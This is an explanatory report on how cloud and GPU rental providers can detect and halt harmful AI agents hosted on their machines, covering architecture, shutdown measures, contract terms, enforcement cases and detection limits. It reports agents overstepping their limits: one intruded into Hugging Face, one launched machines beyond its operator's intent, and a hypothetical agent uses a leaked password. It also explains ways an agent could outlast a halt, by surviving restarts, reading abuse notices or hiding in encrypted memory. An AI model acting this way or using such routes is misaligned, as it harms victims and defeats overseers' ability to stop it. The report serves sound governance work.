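# Cloud and GPU rental providers as points for halting running AI agents

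## What runs on rented machines when an AI agent is working, and what can the provider switch off?

Cloud computing means renting computers over the internet. A customer opens an account with a company such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud, picks a machine, and pays by the hour or the second while it runs. In the basic form, called infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the provider supplies computing, storage and networking, and the customer chooses what software to run. Smaller companies mainly rent out graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that most AI models run on.

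Many AI agents now run on rented servers. An agent is an AI model run in a loop by a program that lets it take actions, such as running code or calling web services, towards a goal. A rented server keeps the agent running when its owner's laptop is shut. Scans for OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent program, give a rough idea of the numbers. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* (2026) reported more than 21,000 installations open to the public internet on 31 January 2026, spread across the major hosting companies. According to Techzine, a separate scan by the firm SecurityScorecard found 40,214, with 45% of them on Alibaba Cloud. Neither count includes installations closed off from the internet.

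A provider can switch off the machines it rents out, so the provider is an obvious place to stop an agent that is doing harm. How much of the agent stops depends on how much of it was running on those machines, and often only part of it was.

### The parts of a hosted agent

| Part | What it is | Who may host it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent program | The ordinary software around the model that sends it prompts, carries out its actions and stores its memory; developers often call it the harness | The operator's own computer, a rented server, or a service that sells ready-made agent hosting |
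| Model endpoint | The network address at which the model answers requests | The model's developer, a cloud, or the customer on rented GPUs |
| Tools | What the agent acts with: a command line, a browser, a mail account, other companies' web services | The same machine, a separate rented one, or the company behind each service |
| Stored state | The log of the work so far, memory files, half-finished output | The machine's own disk, or storage anywhere else |
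| Credentials | Keys and tokens that open the model endpoint, the tools and the cloud account | A file on the server, or a vault elsewhere |
| Payment method | The card, invoice or prepaid balance behind the machines and the model | A bank or card company, with a separate account at each provider |

A hosted agent workload is any part of a running agent that sits on a rented machine. The provider can switch off only this workload. Three arrangements are common enough to describe in detail.

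### A small server, with the model elsewhere

The cheapest way to keep an agent running around the clock is on a small server without a GPU. *OpenClaw* (2026), a setup guide from the mid-sized American cloud provider DigitalOcean, lists a starting price of $12 a month. The customer launches the server, picks a model supplier (OpenAI, Anthropic, the broker OpenRouter or DigitalOcean's own service) and pastes in an API key, the secret string that identifies a paying customer to a web service. DigitalOcean also advises customers to turn off the program's approval prompts, because nobody is there to answer them on a server with no screen, and commands would hang forever. As a result, there may be no human watching when someone needs to stop the agent.

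If DigitalOcean stops that server, the loop ends, so nothing prompts the model again or carries out further actions. But the model endpoint keeps serving everyone else, and the API key still works from any other machine. The agent's mail and chat accounts stay open, and a job it had already started on somebody else's computer keeps running. Its memory files are still on the disk, and the operator may have a backup elsewhere from which to rebuild the agent at another host.

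The model's supplier can also halt the agent by cancelling the key. The server stays up, but DigitalOcean warns that the program will silently do nothing. The agent stays idle until someone enters a working key, possibly from a different supplier.

### Program and model both on rented GPUs

Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model. An operator can load such a model onto rented GPUs and run the agent program alongside it. The prompts then stay on the rented machines, so the model's developer doesn't see the traffic and has no API key to cancel.

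The provider has the most power to halt an agent in this case, because one action stops both the program and the model. Apart from the firms that supply the building's power and network, hardly any other company can do this. The operator can download the public weights again, and still has the outside accounts and any state the program copied to storage elsewhere. But the operator can lose anything that existed only on those machines, such as a privately fine-tuned version of the model or a memory file with no backup.

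### Code execution in a throwaway sandbox

The third arrangement is awkward for a provider because the agent program runs in one place and sends the code that the model writes to a sandbox elsewhere, an isolated machine that may exist for only a few minutes. OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, supports this. OpenAI's *The next evolution of the Agents SDK* (2026) lists seven sandbox hosts with built-in support: Blaxel, Cloudflare, Daytona, E2B, Modal, Runloop and Vercel. The agent program runs the loop, calls the model, handles approvals and keeps the record of the run, while the sandbox stores files and runs commands. If the sandbox fails or expires, the toolkit can restore the saved state in a new one and continue from the last checkpoint. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents*, the host is set for each run rather than in the agent's definition, so a developer can switch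 hosts without changing the agent.

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how its hosted service can replace both the sandbox and the program that runs the agent. If a sandbox dies, the model receives an error message from the tool, and if the model tries again, the service builds a new sandbox from a standard recipe. If the program crashes, a new copy reads the session log, which is stored outside the program, and resumes from the last event. Credentials stay in a vault that code in the sandbox cannot reach.

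Engineers built this recovery machinery so that customers would not lose hours of work when a machine broke. But a deliberate shutdown by the sandbox host is indistinguishable to the program from a breakdown, so the same machinery repairs it and the host interrupts only one step. Stopping the run requires permanently stopping the program or cutting off its model. In Anthropic's service, Anthropic can do either because it runs both. Where the operator runs the program, the program's own host or the model's supplier has to act.

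The older design was easier to shut down because the agent's program and the code it executes shared one container, a sealed-off software environment on a server. When the container stops, the run ends too, which Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* lists as a drawback.

### What a provider can do, from mildest to harshest

A provider can limit a machine without stopping it. DigitalOcean blocks the standard mail protocol on all its servers to prevent spam, according to its *Networking Support*. Since October 2026, customers of its model service have also been able to set a budget alert that pauses a single model key without affecting their other keys (DigitalOcean, 2026). The pause lasts until the next billing cycle or until the customer raises the budget. A provider could technically also pause a key on its own initiative. A limit can slow an agent down or take away one ability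 without destroying evidence, and the provider can lift it at any time.

Network isolation is much stronger. When a server sends out a flood of traffic, DigitalOcean disables its normal internet access but leaves a recovery console where the customer can still log in, list the running processes and trace each to its file, according to the company's *My Droplet is sending an outgoing flood or DDoS* ("Droplet" is its name for a virtual server). The effect on an agent depends on where its model runs. An agent that calls a model over the internet loses access to the model and everything else online, while an agent with its model on the same machine can keep running and delete its own files, but can't reach anyone outside.

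Network isolation is still probably the best of the strong measures for investigators, since memory, processes and disk all stay in place. It is also easy to undo. For example, AWS offers customers an automated isolation procedure that first saves the old firewall settings. A careful team copies memory and disk before isolating the machine, as the software does in AWS's *Automate incident response and forensics*.

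Revoking credentials affects the customer's account rather than the machine. When a customer's access keys leak, AWS can attach a quarantine policy to the affected user. The current version, last edited in March 2026, blocks that user from launching or starting machines, creating new users and keys, and calling models through Bedrock, AWS's model service. It also blocks the deletion of stored files, which helps preserve evidence. AWS designed the policy not to affect existing resources, so an agent already running on a rented machine keeps running unless it was using those credentials to reach its model or tools. Detaching the policy lifts these restrictions. A provider can revoke only credentials it issued, so AWS cannot revoke an Anthropic key or a token from the code-hosting site GitHub.

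Stopping an instance (one virtual machine) ends whatever is running on it. By default, AWS sends the machine the equivalent of a press on the power button, then forces a shutdown if the operating system has not finished within a few minutes, according to AWS's *How EC2 instance stop and start works*. That might give a program enough time to copy its state elsewhere. The contents of memory and the automatically assigned public address are lost, but separately attached disks survive. AWS cryptographically erases every block of the local disks, according to its *Data persistence for Amazon EC2 instance store volumes*.

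If the stopped machine belongs to an auto-scaling group, a feature that keeps a fleet at a set size, AWS's software treats it as unhealthy and launches a replacement. To keep the agent from running again, the provider also has to disable the group and prevent the customer from restarting the machine.

Some clouds can freeze a machine and keep its memory, which would be the ideal way to halt an agent and study it afterwards. Google Cloud's *Suspend, stop, or reset Compute Engine instances* gives a limit of 60 days, after which the saved memory is lost. Google Cloud does not support freezing machines that have GPUs or more than 208 GB of memory, so this method cannot be used when the model itself is on the machine. Freezing GPU machines is possible elsewhere. NVIDIA's *Suspend-Resume* covers how this works under NVIDIA's own virtualisation software, provided that the surrounding software versions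 are compatible.

Suspending an account or project takes down everything the customer has at that provider. Under Google Cloud's *Project suspension guidelines*, workloads shut down, users lose access, and the owner gets an email explaining how to appeal. After nine months Google marks the project for deletion, and it deletes the project about 30 days later, though some stored files are deleted much sooner. Suspending a billing account also halts every resource that the account pays for. Azure likewise shuts down the virtual machines of a disabled subscription, according to Microsoft's *Azure subscription states*.

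AWS is less clear about whether suspending an account stops its running machines. It gives a customer 30 days to reinstate a suspended account before closing it, and closure becomes permanent after another 60 days. David C wrote in *do aws still charge if your account is suspended*, an answer on AWS's question forum, that suspension cuts off the customer's access without immediately "terminating" running machines. AWS uses "terminate" to mean deleting a machine, so the answer leaves open whether an agent would keep running during the suspension.

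Suspension keeps the data, at least for a while, but it can lock out the person best placed to investigate. In *Urgent GCP project suspended for resource hijacking*, a Google Cloud customer described being unable to open the logs or delete the stolen keys that had caused the problem. Google Cloud says an appeal sometimes takes up to three weeks.

Deletion is the last step and the only one that nobody can reverse. According to AWS's *How instance termination works*, termination erases memory and local disks, and a setting the customer chose earlier determines whether each attached disk is also deleted. Deletion halts no more than a stop would, but it prevents a restart from the same disk and destroys the evidence on it.

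### Who rents out the machines

The hyperscalers (AWS, Azure and Google Cloud) are the largest general-purpose clouds. They can take all the actions above, and they increasingly sell whole agents too. Google Cloud's *Managed Agents API on Agent Platform overview* describes one that customers can get through a single request, with the agent program, the model and the sandbox included. When an agent runs entirely inside such a product, one company can stop every part of it except the outside services it uses.

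GPU rental providers, or "neoclouds", include CoreWeave, Lambda and Nebius. In *Pattern matching and head scratching with our new friends The Neoclouds*, a talk to cloud security specialists, Gladney (2026) defined them as GPU-focused IaaS companies that often add only a thin layer of other services. They rent out virtual machines, serverless computing and "bare metal", meaning a whole physical server. On bare metal the provider has no software layer of its own beneath the customer's system, so it can cut the network or the power but has little means of freezing the machine or copying its memory.

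A GPU marketplace such as Vast.ai matches customers with machines owned by independent hosts. A host could be one person with a few graphics cards. Both the marketplace and the host can end a rental, but both may know little about the customer's program.

Serverless sandbox hosts, such as E2B, Modal and Daytona, rent out the short-lived environments in which agents run code. Other clouds are entering this business. DigitalOcean's Harness Runtime runs coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex in a cloud sandbox that DigitalOcean advertises as independent of the customer's laptop. In October and November 2026, DigitalOcean added sandboxes without an agent program and workspaces whose files remain after the customer removes the session. Its new "microVMs" pause when idle, keep their memory intact and wake at the next request, so a paused microVM has not been halted.

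Reseller platforms rent machines from a larger cloud and sell hosting on them. Cloudways, which belongs to DigitalOcean and sells managed hosting on several clouds' servers, opened a service for agents in August 2026. According to Cloudways (2026), a customer can run OpenClaw or a rival program, Hermes, on an isolated instance with automated backups. The customer connects a model key bought elsewhere, so the underlying cloud, the reseller and the model's supplier each provide part of what the agent needs to run.

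When an agent runs on resold machines, the underlying cloud provider knows the least about who is running it. The provider's customer is the reseller, whose account may cover thousands of machines. If a complaint includes a network address, the provider can find the machine, but the name and payment card of the person running the agent are in the reseller's records. The provider can isolate that one machine if the reseller gives each customer a separate one. If many customers share a machine, or the operator keeps opening new instances through the reseller, the provider has to either ask the reseller to act or suspend the reseller's account, which also cuts off every unrelated business on it. Google Cloud passes this work to resellers by advising customers whose main business is hosting others to publish their own rules, accept abuse reports and act promptly on alerts.

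## What do cloud and GPU rental contracts let a provider stop, and how have they been enforced?

A customer can sue a provider that cuts off their service without permission in the contract. The large cloud providers' contracts give them broad permission. Each has an acceptable-use policy, which lists what customers may not do with the service, and a suspension clause, which sets out when the provider may block them. For an agent that has gone wrong, the suspension clause often matters more, because some of its grounds apply before anyone has shown that the customer broke a rule.

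The clearest example is the customer agreement from AWS (2026). AWS may suspend "any portion or all" of a customer's access as soon as it gives notice, if it reasonably determines that one of several grounds applies. These include use that poses a security risk to AWS or any third party, could harm AWS's systems or another customer's, could expose anyone to liability, or could be fraudulent. AWS therefore doesn't have to wait for damage. Its separate acceptable-use policy, AWS (2021), is only a few lines long and doesn't mention AI.

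Microsoft puts its acceptable-use policy in the general terms for its online services, which include Azure. Google's terms of service (2025) cover suspension, and a separate policy lists forbidden uses. Google has since amended both. A large customer that negotiated and signed its own agreement with Google is bound by that agreement instead.

GPU rental providers write their own contracts, so the rights compared below belong to the hyperscalers alone.

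| | AWS | Microsoft (Azure) | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of terms | Agreement June 2026, policy July 2021 | Undated | Terms October 2025, amended since; policy later than June 2026 |
| Intrusion | Forbids violating the security of any network or device | Forbids trying to gain unauthorised access to any service, device, data, account or network | Names only Google's own services and equipment; general bans on illegal acts cover outsiders |
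| Scanning | Not named | Not named | Forbids testing Google's services for weaknesses |
| Spam | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Fraud | Forbidden | Not named; falls under the ban on unlawful use | Forbidden, with phishing named |
| Cryptocurrency mining | Not named in the policy | Forbidden | Forbidden without written approval |
| Wording on AI agents | None in the policy | Customer is responsible for agents it builds with Microsoft's AI services | Policy applies to the use of agents |
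| Grounds for suspension | Risk to AWS or anyone else, possible liability or fraud, material breach, non-payment | Violation of the policy | Uncorrected violation, threat to the service or other customers, suspected break-in, legal need, breach of the use restrictions |
| Notice | Immediate suspension on notice | Reasonable notice, unless Microsoft believes it must act at once | 24 hours to correct a violation, with exceptions that allow immediate suspension |
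| Scope | One resource, one end user, or everything | No wider than reasonably necessary | All or part |
| Customers who host others | Must cut off a user on learning of a violation | Policy also binds anyone who gets access through the customer | Must publish rules, take complaints and act on them |
| Inspection | May investigate, but limits its access to content | Automated checks on its AI services | May review applications, data and projects |

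### When nobody told the agent to do it

Suppose an operator tells an agent on a rented server to collect competitors' prices. One site requires a login, and while the operator is asleep, the agent finds a leaked password in a public code repository and uses it to get in. The operator never asked for a break-in and would have refused if the agent had proposed one.

On AWS, the operator probably couldn't successfully argue that this isn't a violation. It could point out that the policy forbids customers to use the service "to violate the security" of other systems, and that the word "to" suggests a purpose this operator didn't have. But the customer agreement makes customers responsible for everything that happens under their account, "regardless of whether the activities are authorized by you". The clause also mentions the customer's "agents", in the legal sense of people who act on someone's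 behalf, but it covers all activities whether or not software could be an agent in that sense.

This wording is older than the current kind of AI agent. The same sentence appears in the version of the AWS agreement that a company filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission in 2017. At that time it would most naturally have applied to stolen passwords and careless contractors, but it also fits an agent that acts without instruction.

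AWS's suspension clause applies regardless of purpose. An agent that logs in to strangers' accounts poses a security risk to third parties, which is enough for a suspension even if nobody intended the risk.

The same agent would violate Microsoft's policy slightly earlier, at a failed login with the leaked password, because the policy forbids even trying to gain unauthorised access to any service or account. The policy also mentions evading the restrictions in "metaprompts", the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, so some attempts to persuade a model to ignore its rules are violations too.

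Google's policy is weaker on this point. It currently forbids unauthorised access to Google's own services and equipment but has no matching ban for other companies' systems, so Google would have to rely on its bans on illegal activity and on violating the legal rights of others. Google could easily apply those bans to an agent that uses a stolen password. Applying them to an agent that scans thousands of addresses for open ports would be harder, because scanning is not illegal everywhere and Google's staff would have to judge whether it was illegal in that case. AWS could act against the same scanning if it merely looked like a risk.

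Google is also the provider that has started to write agents into its general rules. Its policy now has a sentence applying it to the use of "Agentic AI Services or AI Agents", which the June 2026 version lacked. Google also updated its terms of service in October 2026. According to ConductAtlas, a tracking site whose summaries are written by software, the update extended the existing restrictions on use to AI agents and made customers cover Google's legal costs for breaches involving them. Google defines the two terms in a separate document, so the new policy sentence may or may not cover an open-source agent on an ordinary rented server. Even if it doesn't, the older rules still apply to the customer's use of Google's servers.

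### Why the customer stays responsible

An agent can't sign a contract, pay a bill or be sued, so a rule that excused customers for what their agents did would leave the provider with nobody to hold to its terms. Such a rule would also be very easy to abuse, because any spammer could use a language model and blame it. The customer chose the agent program, gave it the passwords and can change its settings, so the customer is best placed to prevent another violation.

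The contracts also make the operator financially responsible. If the website owner in the example sues AWS, the operator has to defend AWS and cover its losses, because that duty covers any activity under the customer's account. The operator also owes any fees AWS bills during a suspension.

A customer can be held responsible for an agent's attack even when the customer is more victim than culprit. Modal, a company that rents out GPUs and sandboxes, described such a case after an agent used its infrastructure to launch an intrusion into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. One of Modal's customers had put an application on the public internet without a login, and it ran any code a visitor submitted, including the agent's. Modal had a contract with that customer but not with whoever was running the agent. In its statement, Modal recommended stricter settings and didn't mention suspending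 anyone. Terms like AWS's would have let the provider suspend the customer immediately, which would have stopped the attack from that address but also taken down the customer's application.

### How much warning a customer gets

AWS can suspend an account as soon as it sends notice. Microsoft must give reasonable notice unless it believes it needs to suspend immediately, an exception that would surely cover an agent in the middle of an intrusion.

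When Google learns that a customer has violated its acceptable-use policy, it must notify the customer and ask for a correction, and it may suspend service if the customer hasn't fixed the problem within 24 hours. An agent can do a great deal in that time. But another clause lets Google suspend service immediately, despite the 24-hour rule, if the customer has breached the contract's restrictions on use, which include a ban on violating the acceptable-use policy. Read literally, the contract lets Google skip the 24-hour wait for any violation of the policy.

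A customer could object that this reading makes the 24-hour promise meaningless, and courts tend to prefer readings that give every clause some effect. Google can avoid this argument when it has another contractual reason to act immediately, which could be protecting its infrastructure or other customers, a suspected break-in to the account, or a legal requirement. If an agent attacks an outside company from an account that nobody has hijacked, Google would be relying mainly on the disputed clause, though it seems unlikely that a customer would sue because Google stopped the attack a day early.

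The 24-hour rule was still in the October 2026 terms, according to ConductAtlas.

Termination usually takes longer than suspension. AWS may end a contract without a reason on 30 days' notice. It may end one immediately if it has grounds to suspend and the problem can't be fixed, or if the customer hasn't fixed it within 30 days of the suspension. These rules don't delay a halt, because suspension comes first. AWS normally promises not to remove a customer's data because of a termination for 30 days afterward, but the promise doesn't apply when AWS ends the contract for cause. Anyone who wants to study what the agent did should therefore ask for a copy of the data while the account is only suspended.

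All of these powers are optional. The suspension clauses use the word "may", so a provider that looks at a complaint and does nothing has not broken its contract with the customer. The person whose accounts the agent is raiding isn't a party to that contract.

### Agents that break no rule

The three acceptable-use policies cover harm to others, unlawful conduct and the health of the provider's systems. They were not written with loss of control over AI in mind, and none of them forbids an agent from copying itself to another server, running after its operator has told it to stop, or starting more machines than anyone intended. Microsoft forbids customers from extracting the weights of models included in its services, but that rule doesn't cover an open-weight model the operator downloaded.

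If an agent locks its operator out and spends the operator's money on more machines, the operator can ask the provider for help, and the provider would presumably give it. If the operator doesn't notice or doesn't mind, the provider needs its own contractual grounds to act. AWS could perhaps cite its broad terms on use that could adversely affect its systems or expose someone to liability. Azure's policy forbids uses that could harm the stability or availability of the service, which might cover an agent that is grabbing capacity. Providers have much weaker grounds for stopping a quiet agent that pays its bills, and AWS's surest option would be to end the contract with 30 days' notice, which requires no reason.

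Microsoft forbids customers to mine cryptocurrency, and Google forbids it without written approval. If an agent starts mining to earn money, either company therefore has a reason to act, and it doesn't have to show that the agent harmed anyone outside or work out what the agent was trying to do.

### Looking inside the machine

The right to suspend is less useful if the provider isn't allowed to inspect what it's suspending. The three companies' contracts differ quite a bit in how much inspection they allow.

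Google reserves the right to review a customer's applications, data and projects when it investigates a possible violation. This gives its investigators a contractual basis for looking at customer data, but not unlimited access, because Google promises in the same terms to handle that data only as its data-processing agreement allows.

AWS's acceptable-use policy allows it to investigate any suspected violation, but its customer agreement commits it not to access or use customers' content except where necessary to maintain or provide the services or to comply with the law. The agreement takes precedence if the two conflict. AWS could argue that stopping abuse is part of providing a cloud service, which seems reasonable, but a cautious lawyer would tell the abuse desk to start with information that isn't customer content, such as billing records and complaints. AWS may also consider how willing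 and able the customer is to comply, which favours an operator who responds when contacted and has a way to stop the agent.

Microsoft's acceptable-use terms contain no general right to inspect a customer's machines. A separate data-protection agreement covers the handling of customer data and takes priority over these terms if the two conflict.

How much a provider can learn without inspecting the customer's machine depends as much on technology as on law. To suspend service, at least, AWS only needs to reasonably determine that there is a risk, and a believable complaint with logs attached might be enough.

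### Customers who host other people's agents

Many agents belong to someone who has no direct contract with the cloud provider, so the provider's terms require its customers to police their own users.

AWS treats customers as having done anything they permit or help others to do. A customer that learns of a violation by one of its users must immediately suspend that user's access. So when AWS forwards a complaint about an agent to a hosting company, the company knows about it and has to act. If it doesn't, it may be in material breach, which would let AWS suspend its whole account. AWS can also suspend a single end user's access if it can tell that user apart from the others.

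Google advises hosting platforms to publish rules and handle abuse reports, and its contract also requires them to do so. Google added the clause in February 2023, according to its change log. The platforms must also keep a monitored channel for Google and "remove content where appropriate". The clause suits a web host with an illegal page better than a company running a few thousand agents, because an agent's harm usually comes from its actions rather than from a file that someone could take down. Google can still rely on the general rule that customers must not allow their users to violate the policy.

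An older Microsoft cloud agreement (a Microsoft partner hosts a copy) similarly makes the customer responsible for how its end users use the product.

The standard terms at AWS and Google also forbid customers from reselling the services themselves, though authorised resellers work under other arrangements. Google applies a modified version of its ordinary terms to people who buy through an independent reseller, so it can enforce its rules against them directly. In July 2026, Google also added a clarification to its partner terms about abuse by customers who are not covered by those ordinary terms.

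### Extra rules for the clouds' own models

The hyperscalers also sell access to AI models and apply stricter rules to it. Azure's general policy covers an agent running on a rented Azure server, even if the agent calls a model through another company. If it calls a model through Microsoft, its operator must also follow Microsoft's code of conduct for AI services.

Microsoft also has a lower threshold for acting on its AI services. It may limit a customer's access to one if it has a reasonable basis to believe that the use, or the model's output, violates the policy or the code, and it may run automated classifiers to look for violations. Its general terms contain no similar provision for what a customer runs on a plain virtual machine.

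Google has a similar arrangement. Since October 2024, its terms have included a clause on generative AI abuse that lets it use automated tools to flag possible violations and log customers' prompts for review. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) also bans, for example, generating content that facilitates illegal activity or violent extremism. For its ordinary models, Google by default does not log the prompts of customers who have a master agreement, a contract separate from the standard terms. For the models it designates as frontier models, it may log both prompts and responses.

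A cloud provider has the most contractual freedom to monitor an agent when it also supplies the agent's model. An operator can avoid the extra rules that come with the provider's model by running an open-weight model on rented GPUs. The provider can still shut the agent down, but only under its general terms, and it has no agreed right to read the prompts as they pass.

### Parler, January 2021

In the best-known test of these clauses, which did not involve AI, AWS suspended Parler, a social network it hosted that was popular with supporters of Donald Trump. For several weeks AWS had been sending Parler examples of posts that encouraged violence, 98 by AWS's count. On 9 January 2021, three days after rioters stormed the US Capitol, AWS gave notice that it would suspend the account just before midnight the next day. Parler went offline when the suspension took effect.

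Parler sued on 11 January and asked a federal court in Seattle to order AWS to restore the service. Judge Barbara Rothstein refused on 21 January. Parler had argued that AWS owed it 30 days to fix any breach. The judge cited another clause that let AWS terminate the contract immediately wherever it had the right to suspend, and noted that Parler had not denied being in violation when AWS acted.

The court ruled on an emergency request, and Parler dropped the federal case in March 2021 before a final judgment. Still, the ruling strongly suggests that a US court won't force a cloud provider to keep a customer online while the two argue about notice. AWS has since narrowed its right to terminate. Under the current agreement, when AWS has grounds to suspend a customer, it can terminate immediately only if the problem can't be remedied or has lasted 30 days after the suspension. AWS can still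 suspend a customer immediately, which is the right that matters for halting an agent.

AWS suspended Parler weeks after its first complaints, but less than two days after giving notice. The delay came from AWS's attempts to get Parler to moderate its users, not from the contract, and the attack on the Capitol led AWS to give up on those attempts. An agent that is breaking into computers raises fewer questions about free speech, so a provider would hopefully decide faster, but the contract can't guarantee that.

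### An Israeli military unit, 2025

Microsoft acted more slowly in its most prominent case. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, working with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing a huge volume of recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. Microsoft announced an outside review on 15 August. On 25 September it said it had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry, because its terms don't allow mass surveillance of civilians.

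That was 50 days after the report. An earlier review, which Microsoft described in May 2025, had found no evidence that the ministry violated Microsoft's terms. Microsoft evidently couldn't tell from the ordinary running of the service what this customer was doing, or at least hadn't worked it out before journalists with inside sources did.

Microsoft said that it did not look at the customer's content even during the second review. It used its own business records, such as accounts, internal documents and messages, which supported parts of the reporting. This suggests that privacy promises need not make enforcement impossible. But such a review is slow, and according to the Guardian the unit had moved the recordings out of Microsoft's data centre within days of the August report, before Microsoft disabled the storage.

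The suspension was also narrow. Microsoft cut off particular services for one unit and continued its other work for the ministry, including cybersecurity, in line with its promise to suspend only as far as necessary. In principle, an agent's operator could expect Microsoft to disable one machine or subscription and leave the rest of the business running.

### Who gets to know about a suspension

Both cases became public for unusual reasons, since Parler went to court and the press was already watching Microsoft. An ordinary suspension is a matter between the provider and the customer. AWS and Microsoft owe notice to the customer, and Google has to explain the basis for an immediate suspension only if the customer asks. The suspension clauses don't require any of the three to tell the victim, warn other providers or publish a count of suspensions.

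The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting companies, including cloud providers, to report at least once a year on the notices of illegal content they receive and the restrictions they impose. Small firms are exempt. The Act doesn't require providers to record whether an AI agent was involved, so their reports need not show how many agents they halted.

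## How can a provider tell that a hosted agent is doing harm?

Cloud providers don't normally inspect what their customers run, so they have to infer harm from other evidence. Some of it comes from outsiders, mainly as complaints. The rest comes from the records providers keep to run and bill the service, and from security scans, many of which are products that customers buy to protect themselves. Providers developed most of these methods to catch spam, stolen accounts and cryptocurrency mining, and the methods work much better on agents whose activity resembles these abuses than on other agents.

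### Tracing a complaint to a customer

Suppose an agent on a rented AWS server tries passwords on a small company's login page all night. The company's log shows the IP address (the network address) behind each attempt, and a public lookup shows that the address belongs to AWS. Anyone can then report the activity to AWS, customer or not. According to AWS's *Abuse reporting FAQs*, a report of an intrusion attempt should include the source and target addresses and ports, the date, time and time zone, and extracts from the log.

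The time matters as much as the address because clouds reuse addresses. An address that belonged to one customer's server at 2 a.m. may belong to another customer's a few hours later. Google calls the source address, timestamp and time zone critical on its complaint form because its customers launch virtual machines on demand. According to the *Abuse notice FAQs* from AWS, the company works out who is responsible partly from the address that was active when the reported activity occurred. A victim who gives the wrong time zone could therefore cause AWS to notify an innocent customer, who can dispute the notice by replying to it.

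AWS forwards the complaint to the customer and works with them to stop the activity. It may block or suspend a customer who doesn't respond within 24 hours. It never tells the victim who the customer was. The notice arrives by email, and some operators let their agents handle their email, so an agent could read the notice before its operator does, and perhaps answer it.

Victims also have to notice the harm before they can complain. An agent that tries two passwords on each of a thousand websites may not bother any one site's operator enough to report it to AWS.

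The address identifies only the last machine in the chain. If the agent works through a sandbox or a rented browser, the complaint goes first to the company hosting that sandbox or browser. The address can also lead to another victim, such as the Modal customer whose account an OpenAI agent compromised during the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, according to *OpenAI’s rogue agent breached a second company, executive confirms* (Stanciuc, 2026).

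### Network records and bills

A cloud provider can record every connection a server makes without reading its contents. Each entry in these flow logs lists the two addresses, the ports, the amount of data and the time. Separate logs record DNS queries, the lookups that turn a website's name into an address.

AWS sells a threat-detection service, GuardDuty, that analyses both kinds of log. AWS's *GuardDuty finding types* lists the alerts that need only flow logs, including those for denial-of-service floods, spam, cryptocurrency mining, and unusual ports or traffic volumes. An agent that floods a website would stand out, but one that opens a mailbox with a stolen password would be hard to spot, because it makes a single encrypted connection to a popular mail service, as millions of other servers do.

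GuardDuty runs only if the customer enables it, and it sends its findings to the customer. This helps a customer whose account has been hijacked, but does little against one who runs a harmful agent on purpose. AWS also has its own automated monitoring. AWS's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign* reports that this monitoring and GuardDuty together identified a cryptomining campaign that began in November 2025 and used stolen credentials.

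Bills are another source of evidence. In May 2026, an operator gave an agent full access to an AWS account and told it to scan DN42, a hobbyist network. The agent launched five machines with 48 virtual processors each, then repeatedly duplicated the setup. The operator found out a day later, when AWS charged their card $6,531.30. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* describes this case and another in which thieves used a three-person agency's keys to run Claude models. The agency normally paid $10 to $15 a month and was charged $14,000 in one day.

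In both cases, the customer learned of the problem from the card charge rather than from AWS. AWS's cost data can lag by up to 24 hours, while its log of account commands records the launch of a machine within minutes. A provider looking for runaway agents should therefore watch launches more closely than spending. Clouds also cap how many machines an account may run, so a sudden request to raise the cap is another possible warning. But successful customers also grow fast, and an agent on a $12 server can do harm without growing.

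### Looking at a machine's memory from outside

A virtual machine runs on a hypervisor, the provider's software that divides a physical server among customers. Because the hypervisor controls the virtual machine's memory, the provider can read that memory without installing anything inside the virtual machine.

Google Cloud's VM Threat Detection scans each virtual machine's memory just after launch and every 30 minutes after that, while the machine keeps running. It looks for known cryptocurrency mining software by matching exact fingerprints of memory pages and patterns such as the constants used in mining calculations. It also checks for tampering with the operating system's core and, at least once a day, scans a copy of the disk for known malware. The scanner runs outside the machine, so malware inside has a hard time evading it. The scans are on by default for customers on the premium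 tier of Google Cloud's security product, who receive the findings and can turn the scans off.

Mining is easy to detect with all these methods. The software repeats a known calculation, keeps the processor busy for long periods and sends its results to a mining pool, often through recognisable ports such as 3333. AWS's service terms and Google's policy both forbid mining without written approval.

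Agents don't perform a distinctive calculation, and no rule prohibits them. Google could presumably write a memory signature for OpenClaw, since the code is public, but it would also match every lawful installation. Google Cloud gives its customers leaked credentials, cryptocurrency mining, malware and phishing as examples of abuse, but an agent can do a lot of damage without involving any of these.

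### Sign-up checks and reports from model developers

Providers know something about their customers from the start. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, drew on interviews and the privacy policies of large and small providers to list what they collect. The list includes names, billing addresses, card details, IP addresses, device identifiers and the language set on the customer's device. A mismatch, such as a card from one country and a login from another, might justify a closer look. But customers can fake much of this information, and software can now generate plausible photos of identity documents. A genuine identity also shows only who is paying. It says nothing about what their agent will do, especially if its operator doesn't know either. (The US government proposed making identity checks compulsory for foreign customers in 2024.)

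A model's developer is much better placed than a cloud provider to recognise harm, because the prompts and responses pass through its systems. It also sees the address each request comes from, so it could tell the cloud provider which server to examine. But the developer has to notice the harm first. Hugging Face disclosed the July 2026 intrusion without knowing which model was behind it, and OpenAI identified the agent as its own five days later (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*). When an operator runs an open-weight model on rented GPUs, the developer does not see the requests, so it cannot alert the cloud provider.

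### What the provider can't see

Providers' contracts limit how far they may look at customer content, and data-protection law adds limits when that content includes personal data. Heim and colleagues found that providers typically cannot, by design, keep or inspect customers' code and data. This restriction is a large part of why security-conscious customers find a cloud acceptable.

Encryption hides most of what the agent sends. The provider can see that a server exchanges data with a model company and a mail service, but not that the data consists of instructions to defraud someone.

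Confidential computing prevents the provider from inspecting memory as well, because the processor encrypts a machine's memory so that even the hypervisor can't read it. Google Cloud says its scanner doesn't work on such machines. NVIDIA's H100 GPU also supports the technique, so an operator could hide both the agent program and an open-weight model from the provider. The provider could still use flow logs, bills and complaints.

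When an operator rents through a reseller platform, the cloud provider cannot see the operator's name or how much the agent spends. A spike in one agent's costs may go unnoticed in a bill that covers thousands of customers.

### Harmful and harmless agents compared

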